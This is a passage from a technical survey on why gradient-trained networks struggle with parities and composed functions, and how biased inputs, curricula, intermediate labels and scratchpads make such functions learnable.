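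y·σ′(h + c·y) = y·σ′(h) + c·y²·σ″(h) + ½c²·y³·σ‴(h) + …,

where σ′, σ″ and σ‴ are the successive derivatives of the activation. The second step thus includes correlations with y², y³ and higher powers, although the loss is still the squared loss. With fresh examples at every step, the weights contain no trace of the current label and these terms disappear.

For the target y = z³ − 3z, where z is the input's component along a hidden direction, the averages of y·z and y²·z are both zero, but the average of y³·z is 324. In simulations with 15,000 examples and d = 5,000, gradient descent found the hidden direction in two steps when it reused the same batch, but learned nothing when it drew new examples at each step.

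Dandi and colleagues prove that two gradient descent steps on the same batch find every hidden direction along which some polynomial of the label correlates with the input. If no analytic function of the label correlates with the input along any hidden direction, gradient descent finds none of them in a fixed number of steps. This applies to even targets such as z⁴ − 6z² + 3, because z and −z give the same label.

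The result refuted a 2023 conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that reusing examples could lower the number needed only to about d^max(leap/2, 1), the correlational limit for Gaussian inputs. For leap 3 that limit is d^1.5, but batch reuse needs only order d examples for many such functions.

### Information and generative exponents

For targets with a single hidden direction, each kind of query has its own exponent. The information exponent, used in the earlier lower bounds for plain SGD, is the lowest degree of a Hermite polynomial of z that correlates with the label itself. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) introduced the generative exponent, the lowest degree of such a polynomial that correlates with some function of the label. The label is a function of itself, so the generative exponent is never larger than the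 information exponent.

| Target | Information exponent | Generative exponent | Plain SGD, fresh examples | Statistical query lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 | d² | d |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 | d³ | d |
| z²·exp(−z²) | 4 | 4 | d³ | d² |

The last two columns give the number of examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. For polynomials, the generative exponent is always 1 or 2, so none remains hard once the learner can transform the labels. An earlier algorithm for polynomials in several hidden directions also transforms the labels. According to *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024), this reduces the leap to at most 2, and the algorithm then needs only about d examples.

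Targets with a generative exponent s above 2 remain hard for all statistical query methods. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a gradient-based method for two-layer networks that needs about d^max(s/2, 1) examples, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Experiments with z²·exp(−z²) agree with the predicted d². The method combines several techniques, including carefully chosen perturbations of the weights, so the result does not show that ordinary SGD is this efficient.

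*The Generative Leap* (Damian, Lee and Bruna, 2025) extended the generative exponent to several hidden directions. The resulting number plays the same role for transformed labels that the leap plays for correlations.

### Why parity gains nothing

All these methods work by applying a nonlinear function to the label. If the label is always +1 or −1, any function of it is a constant plus a multiple of the label, as in the counting argument for statistical queries. In the batch-reuse formula, even powers of y become 1 and odd powers become y, so the second step again contains only correlations with the label and terms that don't depend on it.

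*Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (2020) also applies this split to random labels, where the input determines only the probability of +1, so the route remains unavailable when labels are noisy. Joshi and colleagues conclude that correlational and unrestricted queries have equal leaps for all targets with two label values. With real-valued labels, the two leaps can be as far apart as 1 and P − 1 for a function of P bits, as in the four-bit example above.

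The leap of the product x₁x₂x₃ depends on the distribution of its inputs. If the inputs are Gaussian, the size of the label carries information about them. The average of y²·(x₁² − 1) is 2, so squaring the label reduces the leap from 3 to 2. If the inputs are bits, the label always has size 1, so the leap stays at 3. For a parity on k bits, the leap is k under the squared loss, and no other loss can lower it. The complexity of about d^k therefore applies to every method that learns from averages, whatever it does with the labels.

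## Composed functions and multi-step tasks

Leap complexity describes functions of a fixed number of bits. Many tasks instead require applying simple operations in sequence to a long input, such as adding numbers column by column and carrying digits. Each operation may be easy to learn on its own, but a learner that sees only the input and the final answer gets no direct feedback on the intermediate results, so it has to learn all the operations together.

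### How composition amplifies noise

Noise sensitivity describes how easily small random changes to a function's input affect its output. Let x be a uniformly random input and y a noisy copy of x in which each bit keeps its value with probability ρ and otherwise gets a fresh random value. At ρ = 0.9, each bit flips with probability 5 percent. The noise stability of a function f is the correlation between f(x) and f(y). A function is noise sensitive if this correlation is close to zero even when ρ is close to 1.

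The parity on S has noise stability ρ^|S|, because each of its bits contributes a factor of ρ. For a function that is +1 on half of all inputs, it follows that

noise stability = the sum over all S of ρ^|S| · (Fourier coefficient on S)².

The majority of three bits has a coefficient of ½ on each bit and −½ on the product of all three, so its noise stability is ¾ρ + ¼ρ³. The parity of two bits has noise stability ρ².

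Now build a tree, for example a majority of three majorities, in which each input bit feeds only one gate. The outputs of the lower gates are again independent random bits, and their noisy versions have correlation ¾ρ + ¼ρ³. The next gate therefore behaves as if its inputs had this lower value of ρ, so we can apply the formula again at every level. A tree of two-bit parities squares the correlation at each level. Starting from ρ = 0.9, this gives:

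| Levels | Majority tree, input bits | Noise stability | Parity tree, input bits | Noise stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.857 | 2 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.800 | 4 | 0.656 |
| 4 | 81 | 0.643 | 16 | 0.185 |
| 6 | 729 | 0.453 | 64 | 0.0012 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 0.284 | 256 | 2 × 10^−12 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.167 | 1,024 | 10^−47 |

After ten levels of majorities, the noisy copy gives a different answer about 42 percent of the time, although only one input bit in twenty was flipped.

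Li and Mossel (2025), in *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions*, proved that almost any choice of gates has this effect. They measure how far a gate is from linear by ε, the share of its variance that comes from products of two or more bits. This share is ¼ for the majority of three bits, ⅓ for the AND of two bits and 1 for parity. A gate whose inputs have correlation ρ produces outputs with correlation at most

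(1 − ε)ρ + ερ².

If every gate in the tree has a share of at least ε, the noise stability is eventually multiplied by about 1 − ε at each level. The gates can differ, but they must read separate parts of the input, and the input bits must be independent.

The result for trees of binary gates does not carry over directly to gates that pass on more than one bit. Li and Mossel give an example in which each gate outputs ten times a majority plus a copy of the first input bit. Each gate is far from linear, but the tree's output always contains the first bit unchanged, so its noise stability does not fall towards zero. They rule out such cases with a stricter condition, which requires that no transformation of a gate's output be too close to a sum of functions of its single inputs.

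### When depth makes learning hard

Li and Mossel combined this with an earlier theorem about noisy gradient descent on fully connected networks whose starting weights treat all input bits alike. The target depends on d bits, and the input contains d further bits that are irrelevant. Training stays close to coin-flip accuracy if

(step size) · (number of steps) · √(network size) · (gradient range) · s

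is much smaller than the noise added to the gradients. The factor s shrinks with the depth of the tree.

The strength of this bound depends on ε. Every gate has at least two inputs, so a tree over d bits has at most log₂ d levels. If ε is below 1, s shrinks exponentially with the number of levels but only polynomially with d. For the majority tree, (¾)^levels is about d^(−0.26), so the bound rules out only short training runs. If ε is 1, as it is for parity gates, s is ρ^(d/4) for a full binary tree, and the bound is superpolynomial. With ρ = 0.75, the lowest value the theorem allows, s is about 10^−32 for 1,024 bits. A tree of two-bit parities is a parity on all its bits, so this case agrees with the earlier results on dense parity.

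For majorities, the weak bound reflects a real difference. A three-bit majority has a correlation of ½ with each of its input bits, and these correlations multiply along the path to the top. With ten levels, each of the 59,049 input bits therefore has a correlation of 1/1,024 with the final answer. Roughly a million examples are enough to detect this correlation, and the number needed grows polynomially in d.

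Even such trees become hard to learn in the agnostic setting, where no function in the class has to fit the labels exactly. Li and Mossel hide a balanced tree with about log d levels on d^(1/3) of the d input bits. They prove that any statistical query algorithm with even a weak agnostic guarantee needs at least d^(c·log d/log log d) queries or correspondingly fine tolerance, for some constant c. This holds for every ε > 0.

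### Circuits whose gates correlate with the answer

A learner can use correlations between intermediate results and the final answer. *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) builds a training method on this idea. The target functions are trees of gates, each of which can compute any function of two bits. The network has the same tree shape, with a small ReLU network in place of each gate. The method trains one layer at a time, starting at the input. It averages each layer's outputs into a single number and adjusts the weights so that this number predicts the label.

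Each gate has only four possible input patterns. When a gate's output correlates positively with the label, the label is +1 more often than usual on patterns where the true gate outputs +1. Training therefore pushes the small network's output up on those patterns and down on the others, so the network learns the gate without seeing a label for it. If the gate's output doesn't correlate with the label, training pushes the small network's output in the same direction on all four patterns, and the information that the next layer needs is lost.

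The theorem assumes that the input bits are independent and that the correlation between the label and each gate that affects the answer exceeds the average label by a margin Δ. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz call the second condition the local correlation assumption. When both conditions hold, the method recovers the circuit exactly, with high probability, from a number of examples proportional to log(d)/Δ⁶. Without the local correlation assumption, no noisy gradient method can learn all such trees, because they include the parities.

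Whether the assumption holds depends on the input distribution as well as the circuit. Parities violate it under uniform inputs, but if each bit is +1 with probability 0.6, its average is 0.2, and each relevant bit of a five-bit parity has a correlation of 0.2⁴ = 0.0016 with the label. In an experiment with 128 input bits, a network with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units learned a five-bit parity perfectly from these biased inputs but failed completely on uniform ones. For circuits of AND and OR gates, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz construct an input distribution in which every gate's correlation with the label is more than (⅔)^levels, which is about 0.017 for ten levels.

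The main limitation is that the network's wiring already matches the target's tree, so the network does not have to learn which intermediate results to compute. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz found a hint that natural data also contains local correlations. They gave a network only a random 3×3-pixel patch of each image in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The right category was among its top five guesses 2.6 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for random guessing.

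### Globality degree and the cycle task

A transformer reads its input as a sequence of tokens, which can be words, digits or other symbols. Its attention layers let each position take a weighted average of information from other positions. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proposed the globality degree as a measure of how hard a task is for transformers. It is the smallest number of input tokens that carry usable information about the label, given a count of how often each token occurs in the input. "Usable" means at least some fixed power of 1/n, where n is the input length. A parity on k bits has a globality degree of at most k.

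The cycle task illustrates this. The input lists the edges of a graph with 2n randomly labeled vertices, followed by two chosen vertices, and the network has to tell whether a path connects those two. In half of the examples, the graph is two separate loops of n vertices, with one of the chosen vertices in each. In the other half, it is a single loop of 2n vertices, with the chosen vertices on opposite sides.

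Any n − 1 edges are too few to close the shorter loop or connect the two named vertices. They look the same in both cases, so they carry no information about the answer, and the globality degree is at least n. For n = 7, any six of the graph's 14 edges are uninformative. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer with 10 million parameters on 512 new examples per step. For n = 7 and above, it failed to learn the task within 100,000 steps, or about 51 million examples.

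They conjecture that a transformer of polynomial size with random Gaussian starting weights can efficiently beat guessing if and only if the task's globality degree is constant. They prove a much narrower result, for a variant in which the graph is either one loop of 3n vertices or three loops of n, and each vertex's name reveals how far along its loop it is. When training follows the gradient averaged over all possible inputs, the network does not learn to do noticeably better than guessing. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) still describes the general claim as a conjecture.

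### Sensitive functions in transformers

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, analyzed the problem using average sensitivity, the average number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. Average sensitivity equals the slope of the noise stability at ρ = 1. It is d for the full parity, about 0.8·√d for the majority of d bits, and 1 for a function that returns the first bit. For the ten-level tree of majorities, which has 59,049 input bits, it is 1.5^10, or about 58.

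Attention averages over the input, so flipping one of d bits typically changes the average by only about 1/d. A transformer that computes parity has to amplify this change until it flips the output. Layer normalization, which divides a set of values by their spread, can do this, but strong amplification also makes the output very sensitive to the weights.

Hahn and Rofin proved a limit theorem for transformers that are much wider than they are deep. If a fixed transformer outputs +1 or −1, and each of its weights changes by a tiny random amount, then on long inputs the average squared change in its output is at least about

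(average sensitivity) / d.

For parity this is close to 1, as large as if the output had dropped to zero, so any solution for parity on long inputs lies in an extremely narrow valley of the loss. For majority it tends to zero as d grows, so the theorem gives no obstacle.

Experiments at input lengths from 4 to 30 agreed with this. The valleys for parity narrowed steadily as inputs grew longer, while those for majority, the first bit and the mean stayed orders of magnitude wider. During training on 25 bits, the loss dropped suddenly just as the solution became sharp.

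The theorem describes the loss near a solution, not the path that training takes, so it does not prove that gradient descent fails. It holds only in the limit of long inputs, and Hahn and Rofin proved it for encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. Globality also leads to a different conclusion in one important case, the full parity. Token counts alone determine the full parity, so its globality degree is constant, and the conjecture of Abbe and colleagues implies that transformers can efficiently learn at least something about it.

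Lintilhac and Shaikh used the sharpness of the loss, or how narrow the valley around a solution is, to bound test error. They built a small transformer that computes a sum of ω parities of D bits each, and showed that the sharpness of its loss is at most of order ω·D³. If training finds a solution that fits all its examples, with weights no larger and a loss no sharper than their transformer's, its expected test error is bounded too. They assume that training finds such a solution, and support this assumption with experiments on sums of parities of up to five bits. After training on 8,192 examples, the gap between training and test error grew faster than linearly with D.

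The bound is loose. For ten two-bit parities on 20 input bits, it becomes informative at 8,192 examples only if measured values replace one of its terms. The fully proved version needs about two billion examples to become informative, although only about a million different inputs exist. For parity on the whole input, the bound grows exponentially with input length if the transformer answers in one pass, but only linearly if it writes out intermediate steps. Both are upper bounds on the error, so the exponential one does not show that one-pass learning must fail.

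### Multi-digit multiplication

As with parity, a failure on a real algorithmic task can come from representation, data or optimization. Multiplication is a useful test because people know the intermediate steps exactly.

In 12 × 34, the units column gives 2·4 = 8. The tens column gives 2·3 + 1·4 = 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds column gives 1·3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408. When both numbers have four digits, the middle column adds four products to a carry that depends on all the columns before it. The outermost columns involve far fewer products.

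Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers on four-digit by four-digit multiplication with 80,800 examples. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, used a million examples of the same task, chosen so that those with many carries were well represented. Neither the standard runs nor the runs with spaces in this table involved any written intermediate steps:

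| Experiment | Layers | Training | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 2 | standard | about 1% |
| Bai and colleagues | 12 | standard | about 1% |
| Bai and colleagues | 2 | extra target: column sum with carry | 99% |
| Satariyan and colleagues | 6 | digits written together | 1% |
| Satariyan and colleagues | 6 | a space between digits | 78–89% |

In the standard runs of Bai and colleagues, the network learned the two lowest digits and the highest one first, then the third lowest, but never the other four. The same two-layer network learned all the digits when it was also trained to predict, for each digit of the answer, the sum of that column including the carry. It also reached 100 percent accuracy after training with written steps that were gradually removed. A two-layer network can therefore represent the solution. Training accuracy in the standard runs was only about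 1 percent, so the network was not simply memorizing too few examples. This points to a failure of optimization. Bai and colleagues describe it as a local optimum, but a flat loss alone is also consistent with a plateau.

The results of Satariyan and colleagues complicate this picture, because putting spaces between the digits was enough, without any extra targets. A transformer predicts each token from the previous position. If the digits are next to each other, that position has to represent one digit and predict the next. A space has no value of its own, which may leave room for the carry. To test whether the network stores the carry there, they replaced the internal state at one space with the state from another example whose column had almost the same sum but a different carry. In the third column from the lowest, counting from zero, the predicted digit changed to match the new carry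 in up to 84 percent of cases, even though the final layer still had access to the rest of the input.

The network thus fails on digits written together partly because this format gives it no convenient place for an intermediate result. The evidence is limited, since Satariyan and colleagues ran this format only once and the format with spaces three times. They also did not test whether the spaces help by aligning columns or by giving the network more positions to compute in.

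Both groups found that networks learn the middle digits last. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports a similar pattern for products of a 40-digit and a one-digit number. Transformers learned the digits from both ends at once, in every output order tested. The usual written method has to start at the lowest digit because the carries move upwards.

Wei (2026) argues in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that the long-range dependencies come from the layout of the problem, not from multiplication itself. Wei puts the products of all pairs of binary digits on a two-dimensional grid. Each step moves values diagonally towards one column and passes carries to the next row, so every cell depends only on its immediate neighbours. A network with 321 parameters, applied repeatedly to the grid, learned this rule from numbers of 2 to 6 bits and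 made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits. Transformers with the same grid predicted single steps perfectly but failed when Wei applied them repeatedly to larger grids.

This shows how much the layout matters once the rule is known. It provides little evidence about learning from final answers, because Wei gave the network the correct next grid at every training step.

### Modular addition

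In modular addition, the target is the remainder when the sum of N numbers, each between 0 and q − 1, is divided by q. With q = 2, this is the full parity. Unlike the problems with a hidden multiplier, the target has no secret part, but any N − 1 of the numbers still carry no information about the answer, because the last number can shift it to any value.

Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2024), in *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, trained four-layer transformers to add 16 numbers modulo 257. They counted an answer as correct if it was off by at most 0.5 percent of the modulus, which is 1 in this case. Standard training reached 1.3 percent accuracy, about the same as guessing (3 out of 257). They then included training examples with many zeros, which left fewer nonzero numbers to add, and added a loss term that kept the network from giving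 the same output for every input. With the same number of examples, accuracy rose to 99.8 percent. It was still 93.3 percent for 128 numbers modulo 974,269, although the tolerance there allows errors of almost 5,000.

In *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026) left the inputs unchanged but replaced a random 10 to 40 percent of the training labels with the remainder after dividing by Kq instead of q, with K between 4 and 9. For q = 97, the sum of 16 numbers below 97 averages 768, so it passes a multiple of 97 about eight times. With K = 5, it passes a multiple of 485 only once or twice. The answer then changes less erratically with the inputs, and the network can learn this easier task alongside the real one.

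These are the percentages of exactly correct answers for 16 numbers modulo 97, with a million training examples:

| How the network receives numbers | Training with extra zeros | Training with a second modulus |
|---|---|---|
| A separate token for each number | 1.1% | 81.9% |
| Points on a circle | 92.6% | 99.9% |

Guessing would give about 1 percent accuracy. Placing the numbers on a circle of circumference q builds the wrap-around into the input, and this change alone raised accuracy for training with extra zeros from chance to 92.6 percent. The second modulus helped with either encoding, which suggests that the lack of a usable training signal was a large part of the problem. The networks could represent the function well enough at this size. But at 64 numbers modulo 433, the second modulus gave only 53.8 percent even with the circle encoding, compared with 11.4 percent for training with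 extra zeros.

### Function composition

The cycle task also tests function composition, since following a loop means applying the function "next vertex" repeatedly. Abbe and colleagues designed it after finding that a model can do well on ordinary data without learning to compose. They first trained a transformer on random graphs with 24 vertices and 24 edges. It exceeded 80 percent accuracy after about 2,000 steps, but further tests indicated that it was relying on shortcuts, such as whether the named vertices had many edges. In the cycle task, every vertex has the same number of edges, so a model can't use that shortcut.

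Each training step used new examples, so a shortage of data does not explain the remaining failure. Adding parameters did not remove the problem either, as the number of steps needed still rose steeply with n in models with 25 million and 85 million parameters.

A limit on what the network can represent is harder to rule out. Abbe and colleagues note that transformers can solve such connectivity problems if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length, but this does not guarantee that a fixed-depth model can solve them for every n. Their theorem for the variant with three loops avoids this difficulty because it covers transformers of any polynomial size, including ones deep enough to compute the answer, so the obstacle in that case is optimization.

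## Data and supervision that make hard functions learnable

When Bai and colleagues gave a two-layer transformer the column sums as an extra target, it learned multiplication without any change to the network or the function. The lower bounds for parity likewise apply to one setting, in which all inputs are equally likely and each example comes with only the final label. If either condition changes, the gradient can contain a strong signal, and ordinary training can learn parities that it would otherwise fail to learn.

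### Inputs that favour one value

Suppose each bit is +1 with probability p, independently of the others, so that its average is μ = 2p − 1. Let the label be y = x₁x₂x₃, and let x₄ be an irrelevant bit. Then

average of y·x₁ = average of x₂x₃ = μ², because x₁² = 1;

average of y·x₄ = average of x₁x₂x₃x₄ = μ⁴.

With a fair coin, μ is 0 and both averages vanish. With a biased coin they differ:

| Probability of +1 | Average of y·x_i, relevant bit | Average of y·x_i, irrelevant bit | Difference |
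|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.038 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 0.960 | 0.922 | 0.038 |

A learner can now test the bits one at a time. The difference shrinks again near p = 1 because almost every input then has the same label.

Another way to see the effect is to write each bit as x_i = μ + z_i, where z_i averages zero. The parity becomes

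μ³ + μ²(z₁ + z₂ + z₃) + μ(z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₃) + z₁z₂z₃,

which is a staircase with a term for each single bit. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) describes biased inputs in this way. The bias reduces the leap from 3 to 1.

For a parity on k bits, the difference is μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1), so the bias has to increase with k. For a parity on 20 of 100 bits, the difference at p = 0.6 is about 5 × 10^−14, which is too small to use. At p = 39/40 it is 0.037, and a few thousand examples are enough to identify the 20 relevant bits. With uniform inputs, the learner would face about 5 × 10^20 candidate sets of 20 bits.

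Correlations between bits can have the same effect as a bias. In *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, Daniely and Malach (2020) take an odd number k of relevant bits and draw half of the examples uniformly. In the other half, the relevant bits are all +1 or all −1, and the remaining bits are uniform. Because k is odd, the label, which is the product of the relevant bits, equals each of them in this half. Each relevant bit therefore has a correlation of ½ with the label over the whole dataset, while irrelevant bits have none.

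Daniely and Malach prove that gradient descent on a network with one hidden layer then learns the parity. After the first step, some hidden units have about equal weights on all the relevant bits and weights near zero on the others. Their outputs depend almost entirely on the number of −1s in S, and the output layer can combine them into the same kind of zigzag as in the explicit construction for parity. The proof requires d to be at least about k^10, ignoring constants, which is about 280 million bits for k = 7.

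They also prove that linear methods fail on the same data. With N features and a weight vector of length at most B, the hinge loss on at least one of these parities is at least

½ − √N·B/(2^k·√2).

Copying one relevant bit achieves a loss of ½, because the copy is always right on one half of the data and right half the time on the other. A linear method needs exponentially many features or exponentially large weights to do much better. This was one of the earliest proofs that trained networks can have an exponential advantage over linear methods.

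The setup is circular as a way of learning an unknown parity, because generating examples in which the relevant bits agree requires knowing S.

### Easy examples first

Independent biased bits avoid this circularity, since the same bias applies to every bit. Biased data reveals the relevant bits but doesn't teach the network the whole function. At p = 39/40, only about one input in 10,000 has five or more of the 20 relevant bits equal to −1, whereas a uniform input typically has about ten. The training data therefore covers only the first few turns of the zigzag. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, found that fully connected networks trained on strongly biased inputs reached zero training loss but still made many errors on uniform ones.

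Their remedy is a curriculum, a deliberate order of training examples. The network trains first on biased inputs, which reveal the relevant bits, and then on uniform ones, from which it learns the rest of the function. They tested this with a network of 100 hidden units on a parity of 20 out of 100 bits. The error on uniform inputs stayed at 50 percent during the biased phase and fell quickly to zero after the switch. Training took 16,000 epochs in total. Without the biased phase, the network still did no better than chance after 25,000 epochs.

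Cornacchia and Mossel also proved that the two-phase method works for every even k up to d, including values that grow with d. In the proof with the smaller operation count, training takes about d³k⁸ operations, ignoring logarithms, compared with roughly d^k without a curriculum. That proof uses a "covariance loss", which subtracts the average label and the average output before comparing label with output. Under biased inputs, even an irrelevant bit has a nonzero average of y·x_i, as the table shows. The subtraction makes that signal zero, so only the relevant weights grow.

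The method needs a source of correct labels for biased inputs, which is a powerful resource. If a learner could choose its inputs, it could set one bit to −1 and the others to +1, and the label would be −1 exactly when that bit belongs to S. By doing this for each bit, it could learn any parity on 100 bits from 100 labels, without gradient descent. Strongly biased data contains many inputs of nearly this form.

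Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, studied a fixed dataset containing a small share ρ of sparse inputs, meaning inputs with few −1s. They compared standard training with a curriculum that uses the same data but trains on the sparse inputs first and then on everything. Finding the sparse inputs only requires counting the −1s in each input, which took less than a second for 10 million inputs of 100 bits.

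Order matters because random batches dilute the signal. If one example in a hundred is sparse, the relevant weights receive about a hundredth of the signal they would get from sparse examples alone, but the sampling noise from the other 99 remains. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi prove that with the curriculum, about d training steps are enough to learn a parity on a constant number of bits. If k is at least 6 and ρ is about d^(−3−δ) for some δ > 0, noisy SGD on randomly ordered data needs at least about d^(1+δ) steps, for any fully connected network that has about d weights and an initialization that treats all input bits alike.

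The theorem assumes batches of at least about 1/ρ² examples. For d = 100 and δ = 1, ρ is 10^−8, so each batch needs at least about 10^16 examples, and the curriculum proof requires about 10^26 in total. The theorem establishes a gap in the number of training steps, but no one has proved a similar gap in the number of examples.

In experiments closer to ordinary practice, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi trained a network with four hidden layers on a parity of five out of 100 bits, using batches of 64. Some of the inputs were sparse, with one −1 on average. A curriculum that showed the sparse inputs first saved the most examples when they made up 1 percent of the data. In a dataset of 100,000 examples, that is about 1,000 sparse inputs. Some 370 of them have exactly one −1, so their labels show whether that bit is part of the parity. When half of the inputs were sparse, the curriculum did slightly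 worse than random order, because random batches already contained enough sparse inputs.

The curriculum does not help with every function. For x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ + ½·x₆x₇…x₁₁, it helped the network learn the first product but not the second. It hardly helped with ½·(x₁x₂ + x₁x₂…x₆), whose first term is already easy to find.

Cornacchia and Mossel describe functions on which the approach fails. A "Hamming mixture" equals the parity on a set S when the number of +1s is below a threshold, and the parity on a different set T when it is above. Suppose the threshold is 40 out of 100 bits and the biased phase uses p = ¼. Nearly all biased inputs then have around 25 bits equal to +1, so the network learns about S but gets almost no information about T. When training moves to uniform inputs, most labels come from T, and the network has to find T from scratch. For any curriculum with a fixed number of bias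 levels, some Hamming mixture is unlearnable by noisy gradient descent in polynomial time. Cornacchia and Mossel conjecture that shifting the bias gradually during training would help.

### Labels for the parts

In other cases the inputs stay the same and the network receives more labels. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this in 2017 with images of 28 by 28 pixels, each showing one straight line. An image counts as +1 if its line slopes upwards and −1 if it slopes downwards. Each example is a group of k images, and its label is the product of their values.

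Their network applied the same image classifier to each picture and passed the k scores to a second network like the one in their parity experiment. End-to-end training used only the product as a target, while decomposed training also trained the classifier to predict the slope in each image.

End-to-end training worked for groups of one or two images but failed completely for three or more, even after 20,000 steps. Decomposed training reached a good solution within 2,500 steps for every group size tested. The two subproblems, recognizing a slope and multiplying a few signs, are both easy for a network to learn separately.

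Learning fails because the label depends on the slopes only through their product. To improve the first image's score, the gradient must contain information about that image's slope. But the label equals that slope times the product of the others, and this product is a coin flip unless the rest of the network already predicts it. With one image, the label is the slope itself. With three, the gradient for the first score is useful only to the extent that the untrained scores of the other two are informative, and the product of two weak correlations is much weaker than either.

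Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved a version of this for Gaussian inputs whose individual labels depend on a hidden direction. The variance of the gradient across possible directions is at most of order G²(k·log(d)/d)^(k/2). They also measured the signal-to-noise ratio in the real network before training. For end-to-end training on three or more images, the ratio was so small that sampling noise and rounding errors could hide the signal. An earlier study of a similar task attributed the difficulty to local minima, but these measurements suggest that uninformative gradients are the cause.

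Decomposed training requires a label for every image. In this experiment the labels took no extra work, because the program that drew each line already had its angle. On real tasks, people would have to provide them.

### Written intermediate steps

Models that generate text can receive labels for intermediate results in the form of a written chain of thought. For parity, the natural chain is the running parity:

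y₁ = x₁, y₂ = y₁·x₂, y₃ = y₂·x₃, and so on up to the final answer.

For the input (−1, +1, −1, −1), the chain is −1, −1, +1, −1. Each step is a parity of two values, the previous result and the next bit. The chain replaces one parity on d bits with a sequence of two-bit parities, which are easy for gradient descent.

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, by Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki, analyses a variant that multiplies the relevant bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. A parity on 32 bits takes 31 such products on five levels. If S is hidden among 64 bits, there are about 10^18 candidate sets, but for each product the model has to find the right pair among at most 94 earlier tokens, which gives at most 4,371 candidates.

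The model is a one-layer transformer. The attention layer averages two tokens, and a fixed function maps the average to their parity. Two equal values average to +1 or −1, which the function maps to +1, and two different values average to 0, which it maps to −1. Because the two-bit parity is built in, the model only has to learn which two tokens to attend to.

The proof assumes teacher forcing, which means that during training the model always receives the correct earlier steps rather than its own outputs. Attention starts uniform, so each of the roughly d² possible pairs contributes about 1/d² to the gradient for a given step. The correct pair always multiplies to the target value, so its contribution remains after averaging over the examples, while the contributions of all other pairs average to nearly zero. With somewhat more than d² examples, a single gradient step makes the model attend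 to the right pair at every step of the chain.

Without teacher forcing, the model learns from steps it generated itself, and errors in early steps corrupt later ones. Kim and Suzuki solve this with a filter. An untrained level outputs −1 almost everywhere, because uniform attention averages to about 0. When the filter detects this pattern on extra unlabelled inputs, it blocks all later levels. Training then completes one level at a time, and a parity on k bits takes log₂ k updates, or five for 32 bits.

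In experiments with 32 relevant bits out of 64 and 100,000 examples, the results were:

| Training method | Result within 350 epochs |
|---|---|
| Final label only | stuck at the loss of a constant output of 0 |
| Labels for all steps, model's own earlier steps | partial progress on the steps, none on the answer |
| Labels for all steps, teacher forcing | solved |
| Labels for all steps, with the filter | solved |

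Labels for the steps were therefore necessary but not sufficient. The model also needed protection from its own early mistakes.

### Scratchpads and longer inputs

Abbe and colleagues, who proposed the globality degree, asked which kinds of written steps help a transformer. They call the space where the model writes a "scratchpad."

An agnostic scratchpad gives the model space to write but no labels for what it writes. Abbe and colleagues proved that this doesn't help on the variant of the cycle task with one loop or three, and they conjecture that it never helps when the globality degree grows with the input. The extra space adds memory and computation, but the gradient still depends on the target only through the final answer.

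An educated scratchpad is trained with labelled intermediate steps. For a parity on k bits, where k is at most half the input length, writing out the running parity lowers the globality degree from k to 2, because each step depends on two earlier tokens. For the cycle task, the steps list the vertices along the loop, starting from one of the two named vertices. This lowers the globality degree from at least n to 3, and a transformer then learned the task easily.

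In principle, training on intermediate steps works for any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, because the steps can record the computer's state at each moment. But whoever writes the steps must already have a program that computes the function.

Educated scratchpads can also fail on problems that need more steps than the training examples. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on 24-vertex graphs with six-step paths and tested it on graphs of the same size with 12-step paths. It was perfect on the six-step paths but failed on the 12-step ones, because it had learned the usual length of the chain as well as how to continue it.

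Their solution is the inductive scratchpad, in which the model computes each step only from the question and the previous step. An attention mask hides all older steps and renumbers the positions, so step 12 looks exactly like step 2. The model now has a single rule to learn and can apply it as often as necessary. With this change, the transformer solved the longer paths, and it also handled longer inputs on other tasks:

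| Task | Longest training input | Longest input solved |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 30 bits | 50 to 55 bits |
| Addition, random spaces between digits | 10 digits | 18 digits |
| Addition, digits shifted at each step | 4 digits | 26 digits |

These results also depended on how Abbe and colleagues formatted the inputs. For parity, they inserted random spaces between the bits, and the method that reached 26 digits required a less natural input format. The improvement is large but limited, because a model that had fully learned the parity rule would work at any length.

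### Correct answers or rewards

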